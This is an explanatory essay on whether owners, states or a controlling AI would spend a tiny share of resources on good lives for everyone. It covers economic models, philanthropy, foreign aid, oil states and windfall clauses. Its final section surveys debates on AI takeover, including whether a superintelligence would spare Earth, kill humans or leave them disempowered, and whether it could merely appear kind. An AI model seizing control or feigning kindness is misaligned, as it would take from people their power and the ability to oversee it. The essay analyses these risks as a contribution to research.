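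Most people probably have mixed preferences. Suppose 99% of the value an owner places on resources comes from comforts that a tiny part of its wealth can fully provide, and 1% comes from some linear ambition, such as filling galaxies with copies of itself. The last unit is then worth 1% as much as the average one, and the threshold is 1% of s0. The outcome depends on how strong the owner's concern for others is compared with its linear ambitions, and hardly at all on its love of comfort.

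Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) gives two reasons to expect linear preferences to dominate. Very rich people will quickly satisfy their other preferences, so any linear ones they have will determine most of their spending. People without linear preferences may also end up owning less, because they would be less willing to trade safe resources near Earth for larger but riskier claims further away. If so, satiation may do the least to lower the benevolence required of the people who control the most resources.

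### What the model leaves out

In the model, there is one kind of good life, which the controller either values or doesn't. But a controller might care about people and still want them to be something they would not choose to be. Dog owners often love their dogs, yet they have them neutered and decide whom they meet. A controller might similarly want humans to be calmer, more grateful or easier to look after, and might change them to make them so.

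Falling prices don't solve this problem. Suppose the controller gives a weight of two in 100,000 to people as it would like them to be, and one in 100,000 to people living as they choose. Both weights are well above a price of one in a million, but the same people can't live both ways, so the controller chooses the version it prefers. A controller that respected people's wishes would stop when they objected, but that respect would have to be part of what ε measures.

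The controller may also want other people to be subordinate. Let d be the value it would lose if they were secure and independent. It will then provide a good life, which includes freedom, only if ε − d is greater than s0. If d is larger than ε, it will not provide such a life however small s0 is, though it might still provide comfort that it could withdraw at any time.

The controller may also see people as a threat. Suppose free and wealthy people would have a chance p of eventually taking everything from it. By giving, it then loses an expected share of roughly s0 + p. If p is one in 10,000, the expected loss from this risk is a hundred times the share spent on the good lives, and economic growth does not reduce it. The octopus comparison leaves out this risk because it assumes that saving the octopuses is completely safe. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence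 with a big enough advantage could use few resources to guard against anything humans might do, but a controller with a smaller lead would have more reason to worry.

Finally, a controller may have many small concerns. If it could support good lives for humans with a millionth of its resources, it could also carry out a thousand other projects of that size, so these concerns need not conflict. But concerns that require the same thing do conflict. For example, a controller might give a weight of two in a million to good lives for people on Earth and three in a million to turning the whole planet into a wilderness without people. The weight on good lives would pass the threshold, but people would still lose their home. Moving them elsewhere might satisfy both concerns, if the controller thought of it and they agreed to go.

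### Many owners

Now suppose that n owners each hold 1/n of all resources. Each has a care weight of ε, still as a fraction of the value it would place on having everything. If x is the share an owner keeps and S is the total that all the owners give, that owner's utility is

U = x + ε × min(S / s0, 1)

An owner who alone gives one more unit loses 1 and gains ε / s0, so the threshold for acting alone is s0, as it was for a single controller. If ε is below s0, nobody gives. If ε is above s0, each owner would give if nobody else did, but would prefer that somebody else gave, so they may all wait.

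Suppose instead that they sign a binding agreement to pay s0 / n each. Every owner then loses s0 / n and gains ε, so all of them are better off if

ε > s0 / n

With a thousand owners, the threshold falls from one in a million to one in a billion. If each owner has a care weight of one in ten million, an owner acting alone would get ten cents' worth of satisfaction for every dollar it gave. Under the agreement, it would get $100 worth, because the other 999 owners would each give a dollar too.

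Each owner still pays a millionth of its own fortune, the same proportion as a single controller would. The threshold falls because each owner has only a thousandth as much to lose but values good lives for everyone as much as a single controller would. If people with smaller fortunes cared proportionately less about strangers, the agreement would only make the owners as willing to pay as a single controller.

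Forethought credits the underlying idea to the economist Milton Friedman. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Friedman on Philanthropy* quotes him as saying that he benefits equally from the relief of poverty whoever pays for it, so everyone might be willing to contribute, but only if everyone else did too. He used this to argue for a negative income tax, through which the state tops up low incomes.

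Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, called such things "moral public goods". In *Moral public goods*, he imagines a kingdom with a thousand nobles and a million peasants, in which each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants. Welfare is logarithmic in income, so a dollar does 10,000 times as much for a peasant as for a noble. But each noble cares as much about himself as about all the peasants combined, so he cares about any one peasant a millionth as much as about himself. Giving away a dollar is therefore worth only a hundredth as much to him as keeping it, and no noble would give voluntarily. But all of them would vote for a tax on the nobles, because it raises a thousand dollars for each dollar a noble pays, which is worth ten times as much to him as keeping that dollar.

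Forethought extends the idea to a million people who each own a distant galaxy. They can fill their galaxies with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with a shared good that everybody values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good. Acting alone, they all choose simulations. If they all switch, each gets a million galaxies of the shared good and is a thousand times better off.

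If m is the value of a unit spent on the shared good, relative to a unit spent on oneself, an agreement is worthwhile when m × n is greater than 1. In the threshold model, m is ε / s0, which gives the same condition as before. But owners give up much less for a cheap utopia, a millionth of what they have rather than the entire galaxies given up by the owners Forethought describes.

Forethought concludes that power should be widely distributed, as long as people can coordinate. Without coordination, spreading resources out can reduce giving. If everyone wants to keep a fixed amount for themselves before they give to others, a million owners will together want to keep a million times as much as a single ruler would, which leaves less to give.

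Another argument for having many owners is that they won't all care equally. If the whole bill were a millionth of all resources, an owner with a thousandth of those resources could pay it with a thousandth of its fortune. If each of a thousand owners independently had a 1% chance of caring enough to pay, the chance that at least one would is over 99.99%. But the same arithmetic makes it likely that at least one owner is cruel, and the generous owner could help only the people it could reach.

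### What could stop an agreement

Owners who would all gain from an agreement may still fail to make one. The obvious solution is an assurance contract, in which people promise to pay only if enough others do. If everyone has to sign, the contract fails when even one person refuses, whether from spite, by mistake or out of indifference. If only 90% have to sign, each person has a reason to refuse and hope that the contract succeeds anyway.

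Forethought modelled contracts that take effect only if at least 90% of people sign. With 1,000 people who each valued spending on the shared good at 1% of spending on themselves, the contract took effect about a third of the time, even though success would bring each signatory nine times what they paid. With 100 million people who valued the shared spending at 0.001%, it took effect 0.001% of the time, even though everyone stood to gain $900 for each dollar they paid. The model has only one round and no discussion, so a few hundred owners who could negotiate and watch one another might succeed much more often.

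Advanced technology could create new ways to avoid paying. An owner who expected an agreement might alter its own mind so that it no longer cared about other people. The organisers would then leave it out of the agreement, and others would pay for the good lives it used to want. If every owner did this, nobody would be left to pay. Owners who can cooperate to fund what they value may also attract threats against those things.

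The owners might also agree on something narrower than good lives for everyone. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values benefits to the nation a hundred times as much as benefits to the world, and who would rather make an agreement with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide. People not favoured by any powerful group could be left out of every agreement.

Real donors don't behave quite as these models predict. The economist Andreoni showed that if people care only about the outcome, the proportion who contribute should shrink to zero as the economy grows. Yet according to surveys he cited in 1988, over 85% of American households gave to charity. One explanation is that people enjoy the act of giving, which would make owners less inclined to leave the giving to others. But Forethought notes that many people seem to give a fixed fraction of their income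 whatever the money achieves, and an agreement that made each dollar more effective would not persuade them to give more.

Chung (2024) offers another explanation in *Differentiated Public Goods*: different people care most about different causes, so someone who stops funding their favourite can't rely on others to replace the money. Good lives for everyone is a single cause, which makes free-riding easy. Owners could divide it by each taking responsibility for one region or group. That would make it obvious who had failed to pay, but each group would depend on a single owner's goodwill.

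Forethought also considers a form of cooperation that needs no contract. A vast universe may contain many decision-makers who reason alike, and someone who accepts evidential decision theory treats their own choice as evidence of what the others will choose. Even a sole ruler of the world might then fund something they all value, because doing so would be evidence that the others were funding it too. Free-riding would be pointless, because it would be evidence that the others were also free-riding. This reasoning depends on a disputed theory of rational choice and on how closely the distant decisions match.

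Forethought thinks taxation is the most promising solution for owners on Earth, because a government can make them all pay, so none of them has to guess what the others will do. A tax of one part in a million would be easy to afford. But a government can collect it only if it is stronger than the owners or if they have irreversibly bound themselves to obey it.

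## Whether human owners or rulers would share

Owners might share even if nobody could tax them, and a government that could tax them might choose not to. The optimistic case relies mostly on how little they would have to give up, while the pessimistic case relies on why powerful people have looked after others in the past.

### One percent of the billionaires' money

In late 2024, L Rudolf L, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, considered a scenario in which only the United States gets rich from AI and its government does nothing for the rest of the world. A few wealthy Americans do care about foreigners, so 1% of American billionaires' wealth goes to them. Rudolf calculated that after that wealth had doubled 16 times, growing roughly 70,000-fold, the 1% could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000.

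The arithmetic is right. Giving eight billion people $500,000 each would take $4 quadrillion. The 400 richest Americans owned $5.4 trillion in October 2024, according to ThinkAdvisor's *10 Most Generous American Billionaires* (2024). One percent of that is $54 billion, which would have to double 16.2 times to reach $4 quadrillion. Their wealth has since reached $8 trillion, according to CultureMap Austin's *8 Austin billionaires land on Forbes' 2026 list of richest Americans* (2026), so one percent would now have to double 15.6 times.

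But $500,000 is a one-time gift. Invested at 4% a year after inflation, it would provide $20,000 a year, which is more than today's world average income but less than a sixth of what the toy case allows. The next table shows how much $8 trillion of wealth would have to grow before 1% of it could permanently fund different standards of living at the same return.

| What the 1% pays for | Sum needed | Growth in billionaires' wealth | Doublings |
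|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly ending extreme poverty ($304 billion a year) | $7.6 trillion | 95 times | 6.6 |
| Today's average income for everyone | $2.7 quadrillion | 33,000 times | 15.0 |
| Rudolf's $500,000 each | $4 quadrillion | 50,000 times | 15.6 |
| Ten times today's average income for everyone | $27 quadrillion | 330,000 times | 18.4 |

Rudolf's choice of $500,000 doesn't matter much, because going from his standard to the toy case takes fewer than three extra doublings. Prices matter more, because he measured wealth by how much it can buy of what humans need, and that could grow far more slowly than the economy. American billionaires own about 1.6% of the world's roughly $500 trillion in wealth, so 1% of their wealth is 0.016% of the total. In the earlier example, where the land people need costs 1% of output, 0.016% of output would rent only about a sixtieth of that land.

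The doublings also have to come from growth in the whole economy. The 400 fortunes grew by about a fifth in the past year. At that pace, 16 doublings would take less than 60 years, but after six doublings the fortunes would be worth as much as everything people own today. If the economy doubled every year, as Binder estimates it would under full automation, the 16 doublings would take 16 years.

In the Astral Codex Ten post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Scott Alexander makes the same argument with a single donor, partly as a joke. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate, so Alexander tells readers who fear an oligarchy that their worst case is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. One reader put Amodei's fortune at $3.7 billion. A tenth of that is less than five cents for each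 person on Earth, and turning five cents into $500,000 takes a little over 23 doublings. The argument therefore works only if growth is fast enough, Amodei is among the winners, and he keeps his pledge.

A worldwide wealth tax could replace the generous donor. At a rate of 0.016%, it would raise as much as Rudolf's 1%, and no owner would notice paying it.

### Why states look after people now

Rudolf is much less optimistic about politics. He argues that since the industrial revolution, states have had unusually strong reasons to treat their people well. To compete with each other, states needed skilled workers, so they built schools. They also needed scientists and entrepreneurs, so they allowed a good deal of freedom. Feudal rulers had no such reasons, and did best by taking as much as they could from illiterate peasants and spending it on war.

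If AI can do all the work, a state becomes stronger by spending on machines instead of people. People also lose their leverage over the state, because a strike doesn't hurt an economy that needs no workers, and soldiers can't threaten to mutiny if machines do the fighting. Rudolf expects people to become irrelevant to the state, unlike the peasants, who were worth exploiting. Everyone's prosperity would then depend on the benevolence of whoever was in charge, so he thinks people should make that benevolence permanent while they still have some leverage.

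His essay became part of a longer series, *The Intelligence Curse*, which compares advanced AI to oil. Oil takes a lot of capital to extract, a few companies and states control it, and it brings in money without most people's labor. Governments that rely on oil revenue often neglect their citizens, which economists call the resource curse. The series argues that AI would have a stronger effect, because it doesn't run out and can replace the officials and soldiers whom an oil state still needs.

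The series also answers the objection that people will always want human teachers. A government that gets no taxes from educated workers has no financial reason to fund the school, even though parents may well want human teachers. The series adds that a state that taxed its AI companies to pay a basic income could fall behind rivals. This risk seems less serious, since in the earlier example of two rivals a fixed payment cost less than two months of growth.

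History fits the argument, but it fits other explanations too. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* cites a sample of 18 countries in which taxes rose from 8% to 25% of GDP over the twentieth century. States needed healthy workers and soldiers during that period, but they also got much richer, and far more people gained the vote. Any of these could have led to the higher taxes.

Pensioners are a better test, because most of them no longer work and rich democracies still support them generously. They can vote, though, and working people support pensions partly because they expect to need one. People could still vote after automation, if elections continue. More people might also expect to need help, since nearly everybody would be in the pensioners' position.

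### Whether votes and property would last

In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander accepts much of Rudolf's argument, including that cheap AI labour would remove a major reason for states to work for their citizens' good. But he expects existing democracies to last at least a while without that reason, which may be long enough. If several AI companies were in a stalemate, or the government controlled many AI systems itself, perhaps nobody could overthrow it. Voters who tolerate great fortunes now because capitalism makes the economy grow might be less patient with immortal billionaires who did no work. Alexander thinks it pretty likely that governments would step in. Taxes that kept the return on capital below the economy's growth rate would then gradually make everyone equal.

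Rudolf doubts that voters would manage this. He cites *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which concludes that large reductions have always come from total war, revolution, state collapse or a pandemic. But a cheap utopia requires far less redistribution than equality would, and a government that would never break up great fortunes might still take one part in 100,000 of them each year.

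A bigger limitation is that only about 13% of the world's people live in liberal democracies, by Rudolf's figures, and 27% live in closed autocracies. Even if every democracy survived, most people would depend on their own rulers or on foreign voters for a share. Rudolf thinks it would be hard for states to extend a basic income to foreigners under anything like today's politics.

One reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that citizens can vote themselves an income if the present order survives. If it doesn't, the reader argued, the rich can't count on keeping their fortunes either, because nobody should expect the new rulers to respect property rights. *On Owning Galaxies* also scorns the idea that people will exchange shares in AI companies for galaxies, and attributes it to a lack of imagination about what could change.

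The dilemma leaves out governments that protect property but ignore most people's wishes. Nineteenth-century Britain had secure property rights long before most adults could vote. A government that drew its revenue from a few AI companies would have good reason to enforce their contracts but little reason to hold fair elections. This would be stable for the owners, and everyone else would depend on their generosity.

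Alexander also describes a future in which very rich people each rule a separate world and compete for subjects by offering better living conditions. Being able to leave would give people back some bargaining power, but only as long as rulers wanted subjects. Alexander mentions that rulers might instead fill their worlds with descendants or people designed to order.

### What the very rich give

The charitable giving of American billionaires is some evidence of how generous future owners might be. Forbes estimated in 2025 that the 400 richest Americans had given away the equivalent of 4.6% of their wealth over their lifetimes, according to Graphic Online. Three quarters of them had given less than 5%, and 40% had given less than 1%. Their wealth was about $6.6 trillion that year, so they had given around $304 billion in total, which happens to be the estimated cost of nearly ending extreme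 poverty for one year.

A few people account for much of the total donated. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune* reports that Warren Buffett has given $68.3 billion, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates $52.6 billion, and MacKenzie Scott $26.4 billion. Buffett is the only one of the 12 richest Americans to have given more than 10%. This pattern fits Rudolf's example, which needs only a few generous owners, but the generous ones are mostly not the richest. Rudolf's 1% also has to reach foreigners, whereas the Forbes figures include donations to every kind of cause.

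Giving hasn't kept up with wealth recently. By 2024, the 400 had given away 5%, or about $270 billion. Over the next year, their lifetime giving rose by about $34 billion, or about 3% of the $1.2 trillion they gained in wealth. Donors may need time to respond, since much of their new wealth is in shares that rose quickly. Still, if fortunes doubled every year, delays in giving would matter a great deal to the people waiting for the money.

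These percentages don't show that owners would refuse a much smaller request. Even 0.06% of a fortune, the share in the headline about Musk, is 60 times the share required in the toy case, so it would be more than enough if every owner gave at that rate and the money went to good lives for everyone. But a person who gives 0.06% to favourite causes may give nothing to strangers in general, and the figures don't show how many owners are like that.

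Billionaires have a mixed record of keeping promises to give away their wealth. The Giving Pledge, which Gates, French Gates and Buffett started in 2010, asks billionaires to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or in their wills. The Institute for Policy Studies found that only one couple among the living Americans who signed in the first year had given away half (Fortune, 2025). Of the 22 American signatories who had died, eight had met the pledge before death. The living still have time, but the pledge is a moral commitment and not a contract, so nobody can compel them to fulfill it. In June 2026, Fortune reported that Buffett had broken from a "lifetime" pledge to the Gates Foundation.

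### What rich countries give

Foreign aid is another comparison, because governments can fund it through compulsory taxes. Rich countries gave $174.3 billion in 2025, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). That was 0.26% of their combined national income, down from the OECD's figure of 0.34% for 2024. Aid fell by 23.1% after adjusting for inflation, the largest drop on record, while the donors' economies grew. The United States accounted for three quarters of the fall. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7%.

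The 0.28% of world output that would nearly end extreme poverty equals 0.47% of the output of the OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies. The world spends eight times that amount on alcoholic drinks. Existing aid would cover more than half of what is needed, but governments also give it for other purposes, and about 13% of it pays for refugees inside the donor countries. Counting money from the European Union's institutions, Ukraine received $44.9 billion in 2025, more than all the least developed countries combined. This pattern suggests that governments are more generous when their own security is involved, although Ukraine's needs were real.

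Voters say they would support more foreign aid. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* reports a survey of 18 countries in early 2026, in which 73.5% of respondents in the richer countries supported rich countries giving 0.5% of GDP as foreign aid. Support was almost as high if the money went directly to people. In the same survey, 59.5% said they would give 0.5% of their own income if everyone in rich countries doing the same would end extreme poverty. Respondents did not have to give any money, and five of the nine richer countries surveyed had cut their aid in 2025. But the answers suggest that many voters would accept a small tax if other people paid it too.

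A cost below half a percent hasn't been low enough to get people to pay it so far, but there are reasons to expect better from a richer world. Suppose rich countries kept giving 0.26% of their income, still produced about 60% of world output, and spent all the aid on good lives. They could provide everyone with ten times today's average income once the economy was roughly 6,000 times its present size. At one doubling a year, that would take less than 13 years. Donors would not have to give a larger share of their income, but their payments would have to grow as fast as their incomes, which did not happen in 2025.

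### What oil states do for their people

Billionaires and aid donors still need other people's work. Governments that live on oil need it less. Carnegie Endowment (2017) blames the resource curse on revenues that are too easy to get and that governments spend too irrationally, and adds that the oil industry is the easiest one to tax.

The most useful comparison in *The Intelligence Curse* comes from the political scientists Eibl and Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each then stayed under one autocrat for decades. In Oman, where Sultan Qaboos expanded public services, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, they fell only from 263 to 109.

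An income at the extreme poverty line of $2.15 a day is $785 a year. Equatorial Guinea's rulers could have given everyone that much for less than a tenth of the resource revenue, and lower local prices would have reduced the cost further. Yet most of the population remained in abject poverty. This is probably the clearest evidence that having enough money to support everyone doesn't guarantee that it will be used that way, because the same small group controlled the money and was responsible for the people who went without.

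Oman did much better without democratic institutions. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers like Qaboos share the money when they fear revolt. This counts against the cheap utopia hypothesis, since a ruler with automated surveillance and armed drones would have less reason to fear revolt. *The Intelligence Curse* adds that a regime that buys off its people can later return to repressing them.

Norway shared its oil wealth through strong institutions. Its national investment fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, and in 2025 the country gave 1.03% of its national income in foreign aid, the highest share of any donor in the OECD's figures. Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, cited in the series, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those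 with fairly high levels of democracy did not.

The resource curse may also be limited to some periods, such as the years after the oil price rises of the 1970s, or to some places, as Smith and Waldner suggest in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. The United States and Canada industrialised with the help of large resource revenues and stayed democratic, and oil arguably financed decades of democracy in Venezuela.

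None of these countries has gone through what Rudolf describes. About 70% of the Norwegian state's revenue comes from sources other than oil, so it still needs productive citizens. Equatorial Guinea's rulers had only a few thousand dollars per person to divide, and they might have wanted every dollar they gave away. An owner with a million times as much could be just as selfish and still have little use for the last 0.001%. The oil states' experience suggests that the institutions a country has before the money arrives make a large difference, which is a good reason to make commitments early.

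### Promises made in advance

Promising to share early may also cost less. If an AI company has a 1% chance of becoming enormously profitable, promising now to give away a fifth of those profits costs it 0.2% of them on average. Once the company has won, keeping the promise costs the full 20%. Companies might therefore agree to share before they know who will win, partly because any of them could lose.

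Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a contract of this kind, called a windfall clause, in 2020. A company that signs one commits to giving away part of any profits above some extraordinary level, such as 1% of world output. If the clause takes 20% of profits above that level, a company whose profits equal 10% of world output would have to give away 1.8% of world output, over six times the cost of nearly ending extreme poverty. This would be about $240 a year per person in today's economy, and $240,000 in an economy a thousand times larger. The proposal has attracted interest, but no leading AI company is known to have signed such a clause.

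OpenAI once had something similar. Its investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and any further profits would go to a nonprofit. Alexander thought this about as socially responsible as an AI company could be, though the nonprofit had never explained exactly what it would do with the money. He guessed the plan might have been a basic income. In late 2024 the company announced that it wanted a more conventional structure, and one investor told reporters that investors wanted no cap on their gains. OpenAI completed the change in October 2025, removing the cap and giving the nonprofit about 26% of the company.

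If OpenAI ever earned 10% of world output, a 26% stake would bring in 2.6% of world output, which is more than the toy case requires once the economy has grown a thousandfold. But the public has no claim on the stake, and the holder's directors decide which causes to support. The episode also shows a weakness of early promises. As the windfall becomes more likely, the people who stand to lose from a promise have more reason to undo it, and they may succeed before anyone has received a payment.

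Founders' pledges leave even more to the founder's discretion. Amodei said in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, signed the Giving Pledge in 2024, and his letter says he intends to support "technology that helps create abundance for people". He could keep that promise by funding more AI companies, without providing anyone else with an income.

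Public ownership gives people a share of the growth. The United States now puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born between 2025 and 2028. If the investments kept pace with an economy that grew a millionfold, each account would hold $1 billion. But they might not keep pace, because the biggest gains could go to companies outside the stock index. The scheme also leaves out nearly everyone in the world. A fund like Norway's could cover a whole population, and governments could buy shares for it while they are still affordable.

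A basic income requires only a tax and a list of recipients, so people would not need to own shares. No large country yet pays one that people could live on. Rich democracies already have tax offices and pension systems, so they could introduce one quickly if most workers lost their jobs, but they could also abolish it quickly.

### Grants and rights

The giver of a grant can stop paying it at any time. For recipients to have a right to the payments, they must be able to enforce it through a court or some other power that the giver can't overrule.

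Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund. In 2016 the governor cut it from about $2,000 to about $1,000 to reduce a budget deficit. Alaskans had treated the dividend as theirs for more than thirty years, but when a state senator and two former senators sued, the state's supreme court ruled that it depended on the ordinary yearly budget.

Alaskans could at least vote against the governor and earn a living in the meantime. One reader of Astral Codex Ten worries that, once people can't withdraw their labour, a government could halve the basic income of anyone whose opinions it disliked. The threat alone might be enough to make people careful about what they said. They would then lose part of the freedom that a good life includes, even if every payment arrived on time.

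Over a long life, even a small yearly risk of losing the income adds up. If there is a 1% chance each year that the payments stop for good, they have a 37% chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. For a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 9,500. Growth reduces the required share without reducing this risk.

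A temporary grant could make its recipients independently wealthy, as long as they could buy the same kinds of assets as the owners and keep them after the grant ended. Alexander imagines a basic income of $50,000 and investments that grow a thousandfold in a year, so that someone who saved half would have $25 million by the following year. If investments only doubled each year, $25,000 would take ten years to reach that amount, so a grant that lasted a decade could be enough.

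Their property would still need protection. If AI systems did the work of police and soldiers, people's rights would depend on whom those systems obeyed. Alexander suggests that the American government should check the documents in which AI companies set out how their models must behave, and make sure the models would side with the government in a conflict with the company. This would help against an owner who refused to pay taxes, but not against a government that had stopped holding elections, unless the systems would also refuse its unlawful orders.

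## Whether an AI in control would leave humans a share

AI systems that could refuse a government's orders might also be able to take control. People's welfare would then depend on those systems' values, and no court, electorate or human army could correct them.

### A hole in the swarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that the abundance of matter and energy elsewhere in the Solar System is not enough reason to expect a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, to leave Earth alone. He is responding to people who draw that conclusion.

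An AI that wanted all of the Sun's energy would surround it with collectors. To keep Earth alive, it would have to leave a hole for the light that reaches us now. Earth blocks a disc of area πr², where r is its radius. By the time the Sun's light has travelled Earth's distance, d, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth's share of the light is therefore

πr² / (4πd²) = r² / (4d²)

Earth has a radius of 6.4 million metres and is 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. The same fraction of $170 billion, which was roughly the fortune of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault, is $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but that doesn't give him a reason to do it.

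Several readers thought Arnault was a poor example because he gives to charity. One put his donations at around $100 million, more than a million times the $77. Another pointed out that the stranger is one of eight billion people, and that giving each of them $77 would cost over three times Arnault's fortune. An AI, by contrast, would have to spare only one Earth, and Arnault might well pay $77 to save a harmless alien species.

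Yudkowsky replies that he means the comparison narrowly. Arnault spends money on things he values. He could spend $77 on each of about 2.2 billion things, but there are far more things he could buy, so he would probably spend nothing on one picked at random. He corresponds to the indifferent controller in the threshold model. The sunlight argument therefore refutes the claim that people would be safe just because space is large. It doesn't show that an AI would be indifferent, which Yudkowsky argues on other grounds.

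### Bodies, lives and planets

Yudkowsky also doubts that the size of the Solar System would matter much to an AI that did care. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, and the sunlight that reaches Earth is more than 200,000 times that. The next table compares this power requirement with the earlier energy budget of 10 kilowatts per person and with sparing the whole planet.

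| What the AI pays for | Power | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy for eight billion human bodies | 800 gigawatts | 2 parts in 10¹⁵ | 0.04 cents |
| 10 kilowatts for each person | 80 terawatts | 2 parts in 10¹³ | 4 cents |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 170,000 terawatts | 4.5 parts in 10¹⁰ | $77 |

Leaving people their planet takes about 2,000 times as much energy as giving them good lives somewhere else, because most of the sunlight falls on sea, cloud and desert. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares list some other drawbacks for the AI in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on a page called *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* The AI would start out on Earth, where it could use the oceans to cool its computers and the ground as material for its probes,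 and doing without them would slow it down.

The hole would be awkward to maintain because collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth, so the hole would have to keep moving through the swarm. The collectors would also give off heat, and if a swarm inside Earth's orbit radiated it evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy in infrared as it gets from sunlight today. That would keep Earth warm without a hole, but plants would die in the dark. A hole would let in sunlight as well, raising Earth's average temperature to around 50°C above today's unless the AI aimed the heat elsewhere.

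An AI that cared about people but not about Earth would therefore have good reason to move them. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt thinks preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the resources AIs could eventually reach. Keeping people alive in a shelter while the oceans boiled would take less. Keeping them only as uploads, which are digital copies of their minds, might take a trillionth or less. Many people would regard being kept only as an upload as death, since they don't believe the upload would be them.

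### A trace of kindness

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) gives three reasons why an AI with no concern for humans would kill them. It could burn living things for energy, its solar collectors would take the sunlight, and people who had built one superintelligence might build another that could threaten it. He acknowledges that these reasons assume complete indifference, but he thinks getting an AI to care even slightly is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the goals its makers intend.

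Paul Christiano replied that Soares should put numbers on the argument. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and Christiano pointed out that people would spend far more than that on minor concerns, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If the gain is so small, even a very weak preference for or against humans would outweigh it. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

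The two also argued about how likely such a weak preference is. Christiano defined an agent's "kindness" as the share of its resources it would spend helping existing weaker agents get what they want. He thinks humanity would spend well over a millionth, which is probably right, since a millionth of world output is $107 million a year. He took Yudkowsky and Soares to be about 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. But humans are the only intelligent species anyone has observed, and Christiano saw no good reason to expect a million times less kindness from an AI.

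He also argued that if a mind has a messy mixture of preferences, as humans do, there are many chances for at least a trillionth of the mixture to be kind. He added that neither evolution nor training would remove so small a trace of kindness, because it would hardly affect how well the mind performed.

Yudkowsky lists about ten peculiarities that made humans kind. For example, our ancestors lived among relatives, had to trade favours and understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. AI systems don't share that history, so he expects them not to be kind. Christiano answered that if ten separate factors each add some kindness, other minds will probably have other factors that do the same. AI systems learn from the writing of people who are often kind, and their makers reward them for behaving kindly. Christiano conceded that if developers kept training an AI on tasks where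 kindness was a serious handicap, the AI would eventually lose its kindness.

His argument is a convincing reply to anyone who is nearly certain that an AI would have no kindness at all. It gives much less support to any particular probability, because a single example can't show how often minds turn out kind. Watching an AI wouldn't settle whether it was kind, because a concern worth a trillionth of its resources would almost never change what it did, and an AI that had only learned to seem kind would look the same as one that was.

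### Survival without power

A common version of the optimistic argument allows for a much larger share, up to a millionth of all resources. On this argument, if keeping a reasonable fraction of humans alive and happy takes less than that, an AI in full control could quite plausibly do it, either because it cared slightly or because somebody else would reward it. Keeping only a "reasonable fraction" alive could still mean a great many deaths. A millionth would be ample if the AI already had the Sun's whole output, but not if it were still limited to Earth, where supporting humans on 80 terawatts would take over 1% of what solar panels on all the land could supply.

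Vladimir Nesov, who wrote *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, thinks that on the present course people will most likely survive but have no power over the future. In reply to a reader, he guessed that there is a 20% chance of extinction, a 2% chance that humanity gets a significant part of the reachable universe, and a 1% chance that AI systems warp humanity into something it wouldn't have wanted to become. That leaves a chance of over three quarters that people live comfortably on a tiny share.

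Nesov's argument depends on AI systems absorbing a little concern for humans, either from human writing or from partly successful efforts to align them. He argues that this might be enough to give people good lives and not merely survival. Factory-farmed animals suffer as a side effect of people getting what they want from them. A superintelligence would have no use for human labour or bodies, so it would have no reason to keep people in bad conditions. Once it had set some resources aside for them, it could use those resources about as well as physics allows.

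This reasoning works for people who already have a share, but it doesn't explain why an AI would leave humans one. Conquerors often wanted land more than labour, and an AI could want the matter and energy that people live on. Nesov accepts that humans needing so little helps only up to a point, and that his argument fails unless humanity matters enough to the AI for it to act.

### Competing concerns

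According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an AI would not spare 800 gigawatts for humans unless it preferred that to everything else it could do with the power. They compare humans to ants. Hardly anyone keeps the nearest anthill supplied with sugar, even though it would cost almost nothing.

The Sun's output would power about 475 trillion projects of 800 gigawatts each, so humans would only need to rank among the AI's top 475 trillion projects. But if the AI had even one open-ended goal, such as making as many copies of something as possible, making more copies could take up all of those places in the ranking.

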